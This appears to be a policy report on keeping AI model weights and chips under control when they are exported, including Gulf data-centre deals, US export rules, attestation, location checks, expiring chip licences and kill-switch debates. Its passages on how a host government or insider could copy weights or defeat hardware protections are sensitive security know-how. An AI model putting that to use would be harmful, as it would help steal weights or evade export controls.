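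| Replacement | Trained operators, parts and fuel | Another government willing to sell uranium | Another model, often the same day |

Closing an account takes minutes. In June it took hours because of the time spent reading a legal letter and deciding how to obey it. The owner of a nuclear plant could act just as quickly, but the host government could then seize the plant. A government that seized Anthropic's office in its capital would get office furniture but not the models.

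Hosted access resembles selling electricity over a cable more than selling a reactor, because the customer never receives the model's weights, just as a country that imports power receives no uranium or plutonium. Unlike electricity, a model's answers can contain dangerous information, such as working attack code, so suppliers of hosted models need filters.

Losing a model is usually less serious than losing a power station's fuel. On the evening of 12 June, Fable's customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model and continue most of their work at a somewhat lower standard. India waited about two years for France to replace the United States as its fuel supplier. Models are this easy to replace only while several suppliers offer ones of similar quality, and customers lose more if the model they lose is far ahead of the rest.

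The June order also showed that a cut-off can be hard to limit to its intended targets. Washington could refuse uranium to India without affecting other countries' reactors, because each shipment had one destination. But Fable served everyone from the same machines, and an order directed at foreigners shut out Americans as well. A supplier that recorded its customers' nationality could apply a future order more precisely, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig has advised companies on nationality checks since the June order. Greater precision would spare the supplier's own country much of the harm, which would make it easier for a government to order another cut-off.

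A second supplier also protects a customer only against the first supplier's decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are competitors, but both are subject to US government control, and in late June the government was restricting the newest model from each. A foreign company that had switched from Fable to OpenAI to get the best available system could not have used GPT-5.6 either.

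## Keeping model weights secret in data centres abroad

A company that runs its model only in its own country keeps the weights out of its customers' reach. But some companies put copies in data centres abroad, where a foreign government controls the land, the power supply and the police. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft said it was using chips in the United Arab Emirates to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

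### Why weights go abroad

One reason to hold model weights abroad is to answer users there faster, though the time saved is usually small. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, and Abu Dhabi is about 11,400 km from Virginia, so a question and its answer spend at least 0.11 seconds in transit. A person reading a chatbot's reply would not notice that delay, but an AI agent that makes 500 requests one after another would lose about a minute.

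Data laws are a stronger reason to run models abroad. Some governments require health records, bank data or state documents to stay in the country. A hospital under such a law can't send patients' files to a model in Virginia, but it can use the same model if the supplier runs a copy locally.

Companies build the largest data centres abroad mainly for electricity and money. The Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, nearly the output of the four reactors at Barakah. Few American sites could get that much power quickly, and Gulf investors can pay for the buildings.

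The US government accepted much of this reasoning in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) concluded that American developers might need large groups of chips abroad to keep their lead, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well.

### Who controls the building, the machines and the keys

The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that one company may own a data centre while others guard it, own the chips, protect the software and use the computing power. The data centre's owner can lock the doors or switch off the electricity. Technicians can open a server, attach a device to it or walk out with a drive, and whoever administers the software can copy files.

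No one can read properly encrypted weights without the key, a long secret number needed to turn the stored file back into a working model. The supplier can keep the key on its own servers at home and send it only when a machine in the foreign data centre starts up. A reactor fuel supplier has similar control over the next reload, but a reload lasts 18 months, while the model supplier can require a new key at every restart.

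Encryption has a weak point, because a machine must decrypt the weights to calculate with them. While the model is running, the hardware in the host country contains a readable copy.

### The Gulf agreements

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. American officials had worried about G42's Chinese suppliers, and the company had promised to phase out Chinese hardware. As part of the deal, Microsoft and G42 gave the American and Emirati governments what they called binding assurances about security and the responsible use of AI.

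Smith told Reuters the following month that a later phase of the deal might send model weights to the Emirates. He said that developers could not yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and that the promising methods were at least a year away. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with extra restrictions on entry, where the chips and weights would be kept. By November 2025 Microsoft had American licences to ship chips equivalent to about 82,000 of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

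The American and Emirati governments announced the five-gigawatt campus on 15 May 2025. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for itself, subject to security and reporting conditions, and allowed the Saudi company Humain to do the same.

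At Akkuyu, the foreign supplier owns the plant and the host country regulates it. In Abu Dhabi, a company close to the host government owns the buildings, and the foreign suppliers run the machines inside. If the Emirati government wanted to take over, it would already have the buildings, so the suppliers' protection depends on their staff and their encryption keys. The two governments named the operators in their announcements but did not say who would hold the keys. The suppliers have even less protection on the chips that G42 buys for itself, because G42 decides what to run on them within the terms of the licence.

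### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI abroad. Each package must include hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security and applications. By July 2026 the Commerce Department had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

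On 16 November 2026 the department chose 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). By then the government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its official language, so the scheme is now called the American SI Exports Program.

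American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". The chosen packages get faster export reviews, government help in talks with other governments, and priority when federal lenders consider financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). On 30 November the department opened a second phase, in which companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering a full package.

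A package's listing on the menu leaves open where the model weights will be kept. Salesforce's package, for instance, uses its own and other companies' models on what Stan calls US infrastructure, which could mean servers in the United States or American-run servers elsewhere. Every package must include security, but that could range from encrypting the weights to ordinary protection against hackers. The location and protection of the weights therefore depend largely on the contract with each buyer and on the export review, which the programme speeds up but does not remove.

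Critics doubt that the programme changes much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft and to stop approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. This matters for control of the weights because a government has the most influence over security terms before it grants its help, and has little to bargain with if the deal is already complete.

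### The Diffusion Rule

The first American rule specifically for model weights, usually called the Diffusion Rule, came a week before President Biden left office. It required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the weights of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. In most cases, officials were to presume that a licence should be refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security was this strict because even one leak would make it hard to stop the weights spreading across the world.

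The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models no more capable than the best open-weight model, since there would be little reason to steal them. It placed no new restrictions on hosted access.

The recipient of the weights mattered more than their location. If it met certain security conditions, a company based in the United States or one of 18 allies could keep weights in its own data centre anywhere except Macau, China and other countries under an American arms embargo. A company based in the United Arab Emirates would have needed a licence to receive the same weights in the same city, and officials would normally have refused it.

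The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained on American chips. A developer in India could have built a model with no American help beyond the hardware and still have needed the US government's permission to move it. The United States had asserted a similar right over plutonium that India made in American fuel at Tarapur.

The rule set limits on chips by country and company. The limits were in total processing performance, a rating on which Nvidia's H100, a common chip from 2022, scores about 15,800. Most countries outside the allied group could import chips totalling 790 million points under ordinary licences by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. This limit could be doubled if the host government promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests.

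A local company that passed a security review could install far more chips, with a limit rising to about 320,000 H100s per country in 2027. The Bureau chose these figures to keep such companies about a year behind the leading developers. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval. American companies with a worldwide approval had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent of it in any one country outside the allied group.

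Companies were due to begin complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officers not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The American and Emirati governments announced their campus on 15 May. Its five gigawatts would power about 2.5 million chips, at about two kilowatts per chip including cooling, so the campus would have been very hard to fit within the rule's limits.

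### From weights to customers

The withdrawal left companies unsure which older duties still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau said in guidance that companies still needed a licence to send advanced chips to any business with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country, even if the business itself was elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). But a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia, because the US government had not treated remote use of a computer as an export.

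The Bureau closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between two sites.

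The operator has to find out who directly or indirectly owns its customers. If it takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive, it needs a licence then. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for an American-owned company that meets reporting requirements. Host governments have no paperwork to complete, but the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or limit their access to chips. A few days earlier, Malaysia had said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and powerful chips (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국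 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States now has detailed rules about who may use exported chips, but no standing rule specifically for the weights stored with them. The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Fable 5 in June, but this is a poor substitute for security conditions that an operator can read before designing a data centre.

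### What protecting weights involves

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, proposed five levels of security for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 a single professional hacker, and level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop the ordinary operations of the most capable spy agencies, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. For level 5, RAND imagined an attacker with about 1,000 people, a billion dollars and several years. It thought no company could reach that level at the time and that developers would need help from national security agencies to do so.

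Companies have since adopted some of the measures that RAND recommended. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. These limits work because the weights are much larger than the answers a model sends to users. At ten megabits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice the theft.

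The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is more detailed. Its security measures include keeping a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and decrypting them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Some newer chips can keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip, and let the supplier check what software they are running before it releases the decryption key.

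The code's minimum aim is to stop insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to RAND's level 3. A data centre abroad also has to withstand its host government, which can order local staff to cooperate, hold the building indefinitely and take the hardware apart in a laboratory. Limits on outgoing data do not stop someone from carrying the drives out of the building.

### What a government would gain by seizing the building

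Suppose a government takes over a data centre with 35,000 GB300 chips, the number Washington allowed G42 to buy, and the supplier's model fills one terabyte. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so four could just hold the weights, and eight would leave ample room for working data.

**If the weights are readable**, the host government can copy them onto a drive within minutes. The seized chips can run more than 4,000 copies of the model, but one copy needs only eight chips, which are easy to hide. If the government later returns the building in a settlement, it can secretly keep the drive. Newer models would soon reduce the stolen model's commercial value, but any instructions it could give for making a pathogen would be as dangerous in five years as they are now.

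**The weights are encrypted and the keys are abroad.** The government has a terabyte of apparently random numbers, and a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. The supplier stops issuing keys, and the service ends as soon as the machines shut down. The government's best chance is to keep the machines running and extract the weights or the key from the hardware while it is in use. The supplier's staff need to be able to cut the power or erase the memory at the first sign of trouble. If the operator kept a spare key in the building so that it could restart quickly, the government is in the same position as in the first case.

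**If only the chips are there,** the government gets a great deal of computing power but no model. It can run an open-weight model the same day, or it can train its own. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second in practice, all 35,000 together would take about 33 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. The government would still need skilled researchers and data, and it could not easily replace chips that failed.

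| | Readable weights | Encrypted weights, keys abroad | Chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model | Works indefinitely | Stops at shutdown, unless the government breaks into the running hardware | Not available |
| Chips needed | Eight for one copy | None would help without the key | As many as the government can keep working |
| What the supplier can recover | The hardware, but not the secret | The hardware, with the secret intact | The hardware |

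The supplier of a seized reactor keeps some influence because the reactor needs new fuel within a year or so. A seized data centre needs electricity, which the host country already supplies, so its supplier lacks that influence. Encrypting the weights gives the supplier some influence over its own model, but doesn't stop the host from using the chips for other models.

The weights are probably more likely to be copied secretly than seized openly. The Emirates relies on the United States for new chips and much of its defence, and an open seizure would put both at risk. Secret copying would be far less risky for it, since the service would continue and the supplier might never find out. Another country's spies could also bribe a technician to copy them without the host government knowing.

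### Sealed centrifuges

Nuclear suppliers have faced a similar problem with enrichment. Urenco, which has British, Dutch and German owners, wanted to use its centrifuges in other countries without teaching anyone there to build them. Its Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) makes the centrifuges and supplies them as "black boxes", sealed units that the customer may run but not open.

ETC supplied the Georges Besse II plant in southern France, which began enriching in 2011, and Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which began in 2010. The French nuclear company Areva, now Orano, bought half of ETC in 2006, but ownership did not give its plant operators access to the design. In the United States, a 1992 agreement with the three European governments let American regulators see what they needed to license the plant, but the Europeans kept the knowledge of how to make the machines.

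Operators can tell from outside a sealed centrifuge how much uranium goes in, how enriched it comes out, how much electricity the plant uses and how often machines fail. They don't learn how ETC makes the rotor (the fast-spinning tube inside), balances it or supports it on its bearings. International inspectors can also check the enrichment level from outside by taking samples and measuring the gas in the pipes.

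The arrangement appears to have kept ETC's secrets in France and the United States, but neither country was a demanding test. Both already had nuclear weapons and other ways to enrich uranium, and both had good reasons to stay on friendly terms with Urenco's governments. The worst known theft of Urenco's technology happened on the supplier's side, when A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor and then took them to Pakistan. AI developers face the same danger, since sealing a data centre in Abu Dhabi does not protect the copy of the weights held in California.

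Breaking the seal on a centrifuge also does less damage than breaking the protection on a set of weights. An engineer who opened a centrifuge would still need special materials, precision machinery and probably years of trial and error to produce thousands more, while someone who extracts a readable copy of the weights has the finished product. However, the owner of a sealed centrifuge plant could rearrange the pipes and enrich uranium to weapons grade without opening a machine, whereas encrypted weights are useless without the key.

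That possibility matters for Saudi Arabia, which wants to enrich uranium. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2023 that American and Israeli officials were discussing an American-run enrichment plant there. Other versions of the idea would use sealed machines that Saudi staff could not open or copy. In November 2025 the American and Saudi governments announced that they had finished negotiating on civil nuclear cooperation, but did not announce an enrichment plant.

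Any such plant would need a centrifuge supplier. ETC could not export its machines without the consent of the European governments that control the technology, and Centrus, the American alternative, is still years from expanding its own plant. If Saudi Arabia seized a sealed plant, it would have working centrifuges that it could not easily replace, much as a government that seized a data centre would have chips but could not make more. Saudi Arabia could still use the centrifuges to start enriching uranium for a bomb, so American operators would need a way to disable them before leaving.

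## Chips that report what they run and can be made to stop

A government that seizes a data centre can run an open-weight model on its chips the same day, because the chips work without any further involvement from their seller. Chip designers could change that. A chip can already prove to someone far away what software it has loaded. It could also show roughly where it is and, with more engineering, stop working unless someone abroad kept renewing its permission to run.

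### How a chip proves what it is running

Suppose a developer in California wants to run its model on a chip in Abu Dhabi, in a building it doesn't own. The encrypted weights are already there, and the developer has the key. Before sending the key, the developer uses remote attestation to check what will receive it.

1. At the factory, the chip maker fixes a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the chip's signatures, but nobody can forge them without the private one.
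2. When the chip starts, it measures the software it loads. The measurement is a hash, a short number calculated from the whole program. Changing a single character of the program produces a different hash.
3. The developer sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip replies with the challenge, the hashes and a temporary public key that it has just created, and signs all of this with its private key.
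5. The developer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and the hashes against its list of approved software. It also checks that the reply contains the new challenge. Otherwise someone could record a good reply on Monday, change the software, and send the recording on Tuesday.
6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the chip that signed the reply can decrypt it.

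If any check fails, the developer keeps the key and the weights stay unreadable.

The weights also need protection after the key arrives. Confidential computing provides it by running the program in a closed-off part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the engineering literature, describes how Nvidia's H100 chip does this. Nvidia burns keys into the chip during manufacture. The chip starts only with firmware (its built-in, low-level software) that Nvidia has signed, and a protected area of the server's main processor can check the chip's report.

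According to Ansari, the main limitation was that confidential computing on these chips did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips at once when the review appeared in April 2026. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would. The largest models need several chips even to answer a question, so a developer could protect a small model this way before it could protect its best one.

### What a valid report leaves open

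A valid report shows that a chip with a genuine key had loaded certain software by the time it replied, but not that the software is safe. If the approved program has a fault that leaks the weights, its hash will still match.

The report also does not show what a customer is using the model for. The same approved program can help one person repair a bank's software and another break into it. The developer can include a filter in the approved program, and attestation then proves that the filter is running, which is useful when the chips are in a building the developer does not control. The filter may still misclassify a request, as it may on the developer's own machines.

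A regulator might want to know things that are harder to check, such as whether a customer is secretly training a large model. Ansari cites an earlier assessment that such detailed checks were not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data.

The procedure also depends on the chip maker. A developer that relies on Nvidia's certificates has to trust that Nvidia issues them only for real chips and keeps its signing keys safe. Attackers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some current protections. A smuggled chip that isn't connected to the developer's or the maker's systems sends no report.

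### Measuring distance by delay

A signed reply can also show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. The signal has to travel both ways, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A signal travels through optical fibre at 200,000 km a second, so a chip that replies after 10 milliseconds is no more than 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

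The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because any delay in the reply makes the chip seem farther away. Cables take detours, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. Each millisecond spent on signing adds 100 km to the calculated limit. An owner can also delay replies on purpose, but cannot make the chip seem closer, because no reply can arrive faster than the signal travels.

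Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km of Singapore, which includes both cities. The chip may have gone to China, or the network in Kuala Lumpur may be busy. The exporter can try again, or use other landmarks and see where the circles around them overlap.

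A cautious exporter would also assume a faster signal. Radio waves travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so someone using a chain of radio links could meet the 10-millisecond limit from almost 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is still farther than that from Singapore.

The chip must sign its reply with a key stored inside it, or any computer near the landmark could answer in its place. Location checks are therefore reliable only while that key stays secret.

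These checks are cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But the checks are not very precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. A signal covers 20 miles of fibre and returns in about a third of a millisecond, so even slight delays distort the measurement. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. A location check also does not identify who is using the chip, so it cannot show whether a data centre is obeying the November 2026 rule on remote access.

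### Licences that run out

Attestation and location checks only provide information, but a chipmaker can also design a chip to stop working when its licence expires. James Petrie, an AI hardware researcher, published one of the first detailed designs for this in 2024 and called it "offline licensing".

The licence is a short file that names a chip, sets an allowance of time or computing, and is signed by whoever has the authority to issue it. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into it, then counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence. The chip does not need a network connection, because someone can bring the file in on a memory stick.

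Ansari describes a later design by Petrie in which the maker spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block creates its own random number and accepts only a licence that includes it, so nobody can use the same licence twice. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

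Renewing a licence resembles refuelling a reactor, but the licence gives the supplier a tighter hold.

| | Reactor fuel | Chip licence |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | A shipment every 12 to 18 months | A signed file, for example every three months |
| Stockpiling | Possible if the supplier sells extra | Impossible if the issuer signs one licence at a time |
| Effect of lighter use | The fuel lasts longer | A computing allowance lasts longer, but a time limit does not |
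| Another source | Any willing supplier of suitable fuel | None, because only the issuer has the signing key |
| Cut-off time | 30 to 35 months at Tarapur in June 1980 | At most three months |

If licences lasted three months and the issuer stopped renewing them on a randomly chosen day, a given chip would run for another six weeks on average. Daily licences would cut this to hours, but then a broken connection or a fault in the issuer's office could stop a hospital's computers. Longer licences protect customers from such accidents and give them more time to find other chips.

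A chip whose licence has expired might stop altogether or only slow down. Ansari describes a version from RAND in which the chip falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance, and compares it to an Intel product that unlocks features of a processor for a fee. If a government seized 35,000 chips and their licences then expired, the chips would together have the computing power of 350 at full speed. A training run that had taken 33 days would take about nine years. But one copy of a large model needs only about eight chips at full speed, so the slowed chips could still do the work of some 40 copies, although each answer would take much longer. The fallback would therefore make training a new model impractical, but the government could still use a stolen one for a few dangerous tasks.

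### A guard built around the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general system called "flexHEG". ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The system puts a second, simpler processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can monitor the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys, and the maker can also design it to destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

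The guard processor could check many kinds of rules. It could report that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or how the model works. It could also refuse to run certain jobs without a valid licence, or encrypt a model's weights so that only other approved devices could read them.

The last of these would help an AI exporter most. A developer could let a foreign government run its model on approved devices in the government's own building. The government could use the model privately, and the developer could not cut off its access, as it can with hosted access. The developer would still know that nobody could copy the weights or remove the filters.

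But the guard processor could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip until the update arrived. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by refusing to sign, so the customer's access would no longer be secure. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should have that power, with options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. A customer that wanted a lasting guarantee of access would need a place in the group and enough votes to block a shutdown.

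Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it. This can support claims about what a chip has already done, provided nobody could open large numbers of devices unnoticed. The second kind disables the chip during an attack. Promises about future use need this kind, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could otherwise remove the safeguard and keep using the chip.

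### What works on today's chips

Ansari rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based the ratings on published work rather than new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The table gives the ratings for the functions that matter most to an exporter.

| Function | On current chips | What is missing | Rating |
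|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Present on the H100 | Coverage of large groups of chips, and resistance to a state that holds them | Near-term for commercial use; otherwise needs research |
| Location by delay | The H100 has suitable security features | Landmark servers and software | Near-term |
| Counting operations | Counters for finding faults, which firmware can reach | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Needs research |
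| Off-switch with expiring licences | No dedicated circuits | New security blocks on the chip | Needs research |
| Guard processor and enclosure | None | Both | Needs research |
| Approval by several governments | None | A prototype and rules for sharing the keys | Speculative |

Firmware would be a quicker way to add licences. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to change the firmware on existing chips so that they need occasional permission from the manufacturer or a regulator. Such a licence would be less secure than one built into the circuits, and chip makers would have to cooperate, because current chips accept only firmware their makers have signed.

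New hardware takes years because manufacturers must design it and then wait for customers to replace their old chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add new hardware to all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, they would finish between 2030 and 2034, well after Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale deployment by 2027. Ansari cites another estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Onni Aarne co-wrote both estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

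The cost of the full system is still uncertain. Petrie and Aarne do not estimate it, but they suggest that buyers would accept an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required the system, and 20 per cent if leaders at the highest level wanted it. For a $10 billion data centre, those shares come to $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion.

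### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Ansari argues that AI chips should meet the IAEA's standard, under which tampering must leave evidence, rather than be impossible to break. Attestation could replace inspection visits like those at Bushehr, where an IAEA inspector may not find a broken seal or see the camera recordings until three months after something has gone wrong. A chip maker could check an attestation every minute from another continent.

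A reactor inspector is on site and can replace a damaged seal, count the fuel assemblies and ask what is behind a locked door. Chip attestation, by contrast, covers only the chips that take part, so a verifier also needs a list of every chip sold and someone to look for the missing ones. An exporter that relies on tamper-evident enclosures also needs people to examine them.

Sampling can keep that work manageable. Suppose a data centre has 35,000 chips and its owner has opened the enclosures of 350 of them. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that has been opened. If the owner has opened only eight, enough to run one copy of a large model, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Visits can therefore deter the secret use of many chips for training, but inspectors would probably miss the few chips needed to run a single stolen model.

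The instruments also differ in who owns them. The IAEA chooses and checks its own seals, and answers to a board of many governments. Nvidia, which is subject to American law, supplies the key inside its chips, and the host country has no independent way to check what else Nvidia has put there. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design of the guard processor so that all sides can examine it.

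A chip that needs a fresh licence to keep running would stop by itself if its owner disconnected it and refused all further checks. A seal has no such effect when a host country refuses to cooperate. When Iran refused to admit inspectors, the IAEA could only report the refusal.

### What Nvidia requires so far

Nvidia's customers can use the attestation features on its data-centre chips to protect their own data and software. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for tracking chips. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), the tool is free and open source, and lets customers see where their chips are, monitor their condition and check their integrity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that it estimates location from data sent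 by the servers and from communication delays.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool. These are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool is meant to let them prove their chips' identity and location when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia also said it would keep checking chips at customers' sites after delivery, much as the United States once inspected the reactors it had supplied.

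The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is still few compared with the 2.5 million or so that the campus planned for Abu Dhabi could power alone. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the new requirement would begin. One American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly promise to install the tool if that helped customers get approval for chips.

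That reseller's customers are not the ones most likely to smuggle. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The tool works only if the customer installs it, which a smuggler will not do. It could still narrow the search for smuggled chips, because a chip that Nvidia sold to a neocloud but that never appears in the neocloud's reports would warrant questions. But Nvidia cannot use the tool to turn off a chip that has disappeared.

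### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers want to make such checks compulsory. They introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July 2025, a redraft had softened the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extends the deadline for location checks from 180 days after enactment to one year.

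*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed in June 2026, would add a version of the act to the House's annual defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it need not be electronic. The department could accept regular audits at the customer's site, regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips, or location checks based on signal delay. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would be the nearest thing in the AI trade to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material.

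The act states that nothing in it directs the department to require hardware changes for location checks or a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing disables a chip outside a permitted area). These clauses do not forbid off-switches. The department would have to consider stronger mechanisms within two years and could later require them. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

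In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knows the date can borrow chips to replace missing ones or move illegal ones out, so Rehman argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The criticism is sound and also applies to the June text, but the Commerce Department could fix the problem in its regulations without waiting for Congress. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the June version became law at the end of 2026, draft regulations would be due in September 2027 and the first requirements at the end of that year.

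In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use a location tool makes Foster's account easier to believe, at least for software that measures delay.

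The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but its chances had improved. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and other chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so the June version is only a guide to what it will require.

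### The argument over kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against off-switches in a post that the company published in English and Chinese. He was replying both to a Chinese regulator, which had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), and to lawmakers in Washington, who were considering tracking requirements.

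Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that the company's chips have none of these features and never should. Anyone who discovered how to use a built-in kill switch could shut down computers everywhere, and Nvidia's processors are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centres. Hardware faults are also hard to fix after a chip has left the factory. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake, and prefers optional software that customers control.

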